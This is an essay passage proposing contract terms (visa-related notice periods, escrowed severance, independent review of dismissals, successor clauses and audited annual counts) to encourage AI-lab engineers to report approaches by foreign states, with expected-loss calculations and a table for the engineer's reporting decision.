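It is unclear whether paid leave preserves a worker's H-1B status. Mehta describes a 1999 letter in which an immigration official wrote that workers who had lost their jobs did not keep their status just because a severance package paid their normal salary for 60 days. In 2001 another official accepted that a worker on genuine leave keeps that status as long as the employment relationship continues. A 2020 policy memo from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles visa petitions, lets individual officers decide whether a worker has gone too long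 without productive work.

Lawyers also disagree about when the 60 days begin. Reiff's *USCIS Clarifies Start Date for Maximum 60-Day Grace Period* reports that USCIS said in March 2023 that it typically counts from the last day for which the worker is paid. AV Law Office tells clients to count from the last day of productive work, even if pay continues. Manifest Law points out that the proposed rule doesn't settle this.

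The safest term is therefore six months' notice with real work. Before dismissing the engineer for anything except serious misconduct, the company would keep him employed for those six months on tasks that need no sensitive access, such as public research or documentation. The work should stay within the job described in his visa petition, or the company may have to amend the petition. He should also be careful about travelling abroad, because a border officer may ask what he does. At the salaries Anthropic's engineers report, the six months would cost the company about $140,000.

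The company should also pay for an immigration lawyer who represents only the employee. The lawyer who filed his visa petition may also represent the company and, if so, can't freely advise him about a dispute with it.

Starting the permanent residence process early would help more than any notice period. Once the government has approved an employer's immigrant petition, the worker can normally keep his place in the queue when he changes employer. If his own application for residence has been pending for 180 days, he can move to a similar job without starting again. Some workers with an approved petition can also seek a temporary work permit in compelling circumstances, which the government says can include retaliation by an employer, but Mehta says it has issued very few. A company could promise to begin sponsorship within a year of hiring and never to withdraw an approved petition because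 of a report.

### Sales, amendments and published counts

A buyer can acquire a company's models without taking on its promises to staff. The agreement should therefore bind any successor and forbid an asset sale unless the buyer signs it too. Twitter's merger agreement provided for staff severance on existing terms for a year after the takeover, but a Delaware magistrate judge recommended dismissing claims based on a breach of that agreement. A promise between buyer and seller may give staff no right to sue, so the successor term has to be in the employee's own contract. It would cost a buyer very little, because it covers only people who have reported within the past three years.

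New managers can also amend a promise. Under *Asmus*, a company may cancel a policy for the future after reasonable notice. The design would still allow this for people who have not yet reported, since a company will not sign something it can never change. But once someone reports, nobody could change the terms for that person without their written consent. Some rabbi trusts similarly forbid amendment after a takeover.

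Colleagues still need evidence that the company keeps its word. Every year it should publish how many employees reported foreign pressure, how many of them still worked there with the same access after one year and after three, how many dismissals the reviewer considered, and how many she refused. An outside auditor should check the figures. If reports are few, the company could publish three-year totals, or several companies could pool their figures.

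A clean record takes a long time to become convincing. The engineer would report only if he put the chance of punishment below 10%. If the true rate were 10%, 28 reports in a row would still go unpunished slightly more than 5% of the time (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052). He would therefore need to see 29 reports, all unpunished, to be 95% confident that the rate was lower. A company that receives two reports a year would take more than 14 years to reach that number, so publishing counts alone wouldn't be enough to convince him.

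### Rerunning the example

The engineer's loss from dismissal, L, is $1.5 million, and his expected cost of silence, S, is $150,000. The new terms lower L without changing S, because the company owes nothing to someone it dismisses for hiding an approach.

If the only guarantee were a right to sue, L would stay above $1.1 million. Escrow makes payment much more likely. If he is 95% sure of getting the $1.2 million, it is worth $1.14 million to him, and L falls to $360,000.

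Independent review lowers p, the chance of punishment. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance he will be dismissed for reporting, and that the reviewer would stop three out of five unjustified dismissals. His estimate of p then falls to 8%.

As before, his fear of a lasting loss of access adds $140,000. If his employer promised to restrict his access for 90 days at full pay and then return him to the same or comparable work, the restriction would cost him only $40,000.

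The table gives his expected loss from reporting under each combination of secured money, independent review and a limit on lost access. He reports if the total is below $150,000.

| Terms | Expected loss from dismissal | Expected loss of access | Total | Does he report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $140,000 | $440,000 | No |
| Limit on lost access | $300,000 | $40,000 | $340,000 | No |
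| Review | $120,000 | $140,000 | $260,000 | No |
| Secured money | $72,000 | $140,000 | $212,000 | No |
| Money and review | $28,800 | $140,000 | $168,800 | No |
| Review and limit | $120,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 | No |
| Money and limit | $72,000 | $40,000 | $112,000 | Yes |
| All three | $28,800 | $40,000 | $68,800 | Yes |

No single term persuades him to report, but money and a limit on lost access together do, as long as he puts the chance of dismissal below about 31%. That threshold also makes a short record more useful, because nine good outcomes in a row would make him 95% confident that the chance was below it.

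The visa terms matter most to someone who deeply distrusts the company. Leaving the country accounts for $300,000 of the $360,000 that remains in L. If six months' notice and a good lawyer halve the chance that he has to leave, L falls to $210,000. With every term in place, he would report even if he was certain the head of security wanted to dismiss him, because the reviewer would stop her most of the time and the rest of his loss would be small. None of these terms helps if he stays silent to protect his brother.

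### Would staff invent approaches?

People may lie to get job security. When Mechtenberg and colleagues gave laboratory subjects protection for any report, false reports rose sharply. Whistleblower Network News, by contrast, quotes Theo Nyreröd, a researcher on whistleblowing, as saying there is no evidence that whistleblower channels produce significant numbers of malicious reports. But most of those channels don't offer a year's pay and continued vesting, so the same may not be true of a promise that does.

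The danger of invented reports is greatest before layoffs. If an employee saw a 10% chance of being laid off, and a report guaranteed him $1.2 million if he was, falsely reporting an approach by a stranger at a conference would have an expected value of $120,000. The design therefore treats a genuine layoff as good cause. If the company shows the reviewer that it would have laid him off even without the report, it owes him only what other laid-off staff receive. The report has then gained him only a review and some paid notice.

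A knowingly false report would also count as misconduct, but the company would have to prove the employee lied, which it will rarely be able to do. Some people will therefore get three years of protection they don't deserve. The company has to accept this, because protecting only confirmed reports would leave out employees whose suspicions can't be confirmed, such as someone who met a friendly stranger.

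### Keeping a pressured employee near model weights

The promise guarantees pay, grade and comparable work, but lets the company remove an employee's access to the weights within the hour. If it also guaranteed access, a security team would be right to object that it had to keep a real risk close to the company's most valuable secrets.

Separating pay from access also changes what the company gains by dismissing him. While he keeps his access, replacing him saves the company $4 million, so it would still gain $2.8 million after breaking its promise and paying him $1.2 million. If it first moves him to less sensitive work and his chance of leaking falls to 0.2%, the expected loss is $1 million. Dismissing him would then cost $2.2 million (the payment plus $1 million to replace him) to avoid an expected loss of $1 million, so the company does better by keeping him.

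This calculation fails for a company worth $1 trillion. If a leak would cost its shareholders $10 billion, even a 0.2% chance of one is an expected loss of $20 million, and no payment tied to the engineer's own loss will outweigh that. The engineer's protection then depends on the reviewer's power to refuse the dismissal. The company would accept some risk that it could remove by dismissing the engineer, in return for hearing about approaches it would otherwise miss. A very cautious company might reasonably decline that exchange for the handful of people who can copy the weights, but it should tell them so before they report anything.

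A small company may have no comparable work away from its main model. It could offer a longer paid notice period instead, and should say in the agreement that this is all it can do.

### Would special terms mark out foreign nationals?

If only foreign nationals received this protection, their colleagues would learn that the company sees them as targets. The company could also face discrimination claims, including from citizens who wanted the same protection. It should therefore give every employee the same agreement on the first day, so that no one can infer anything from who has signed. Citizens need the protection too, since foreign states also approach them.

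Even the visa terms can apply to all staff if they are written to cover any employee whose right to live where they work depends on the job, including an American in the London office. Extending the agreement to everyone adds little cost, because the company deposits money only after somebody reports.

Terms that are the same for everyone may still affect some employees more than others. If managers renew access restrictions more often for employees born in certain countries, the published totals won't show it, and publishing figures by country could make individuals identifiable. The reviewer could compare the restrictions confidentially each year and order the company to lift any that the company can't justify.
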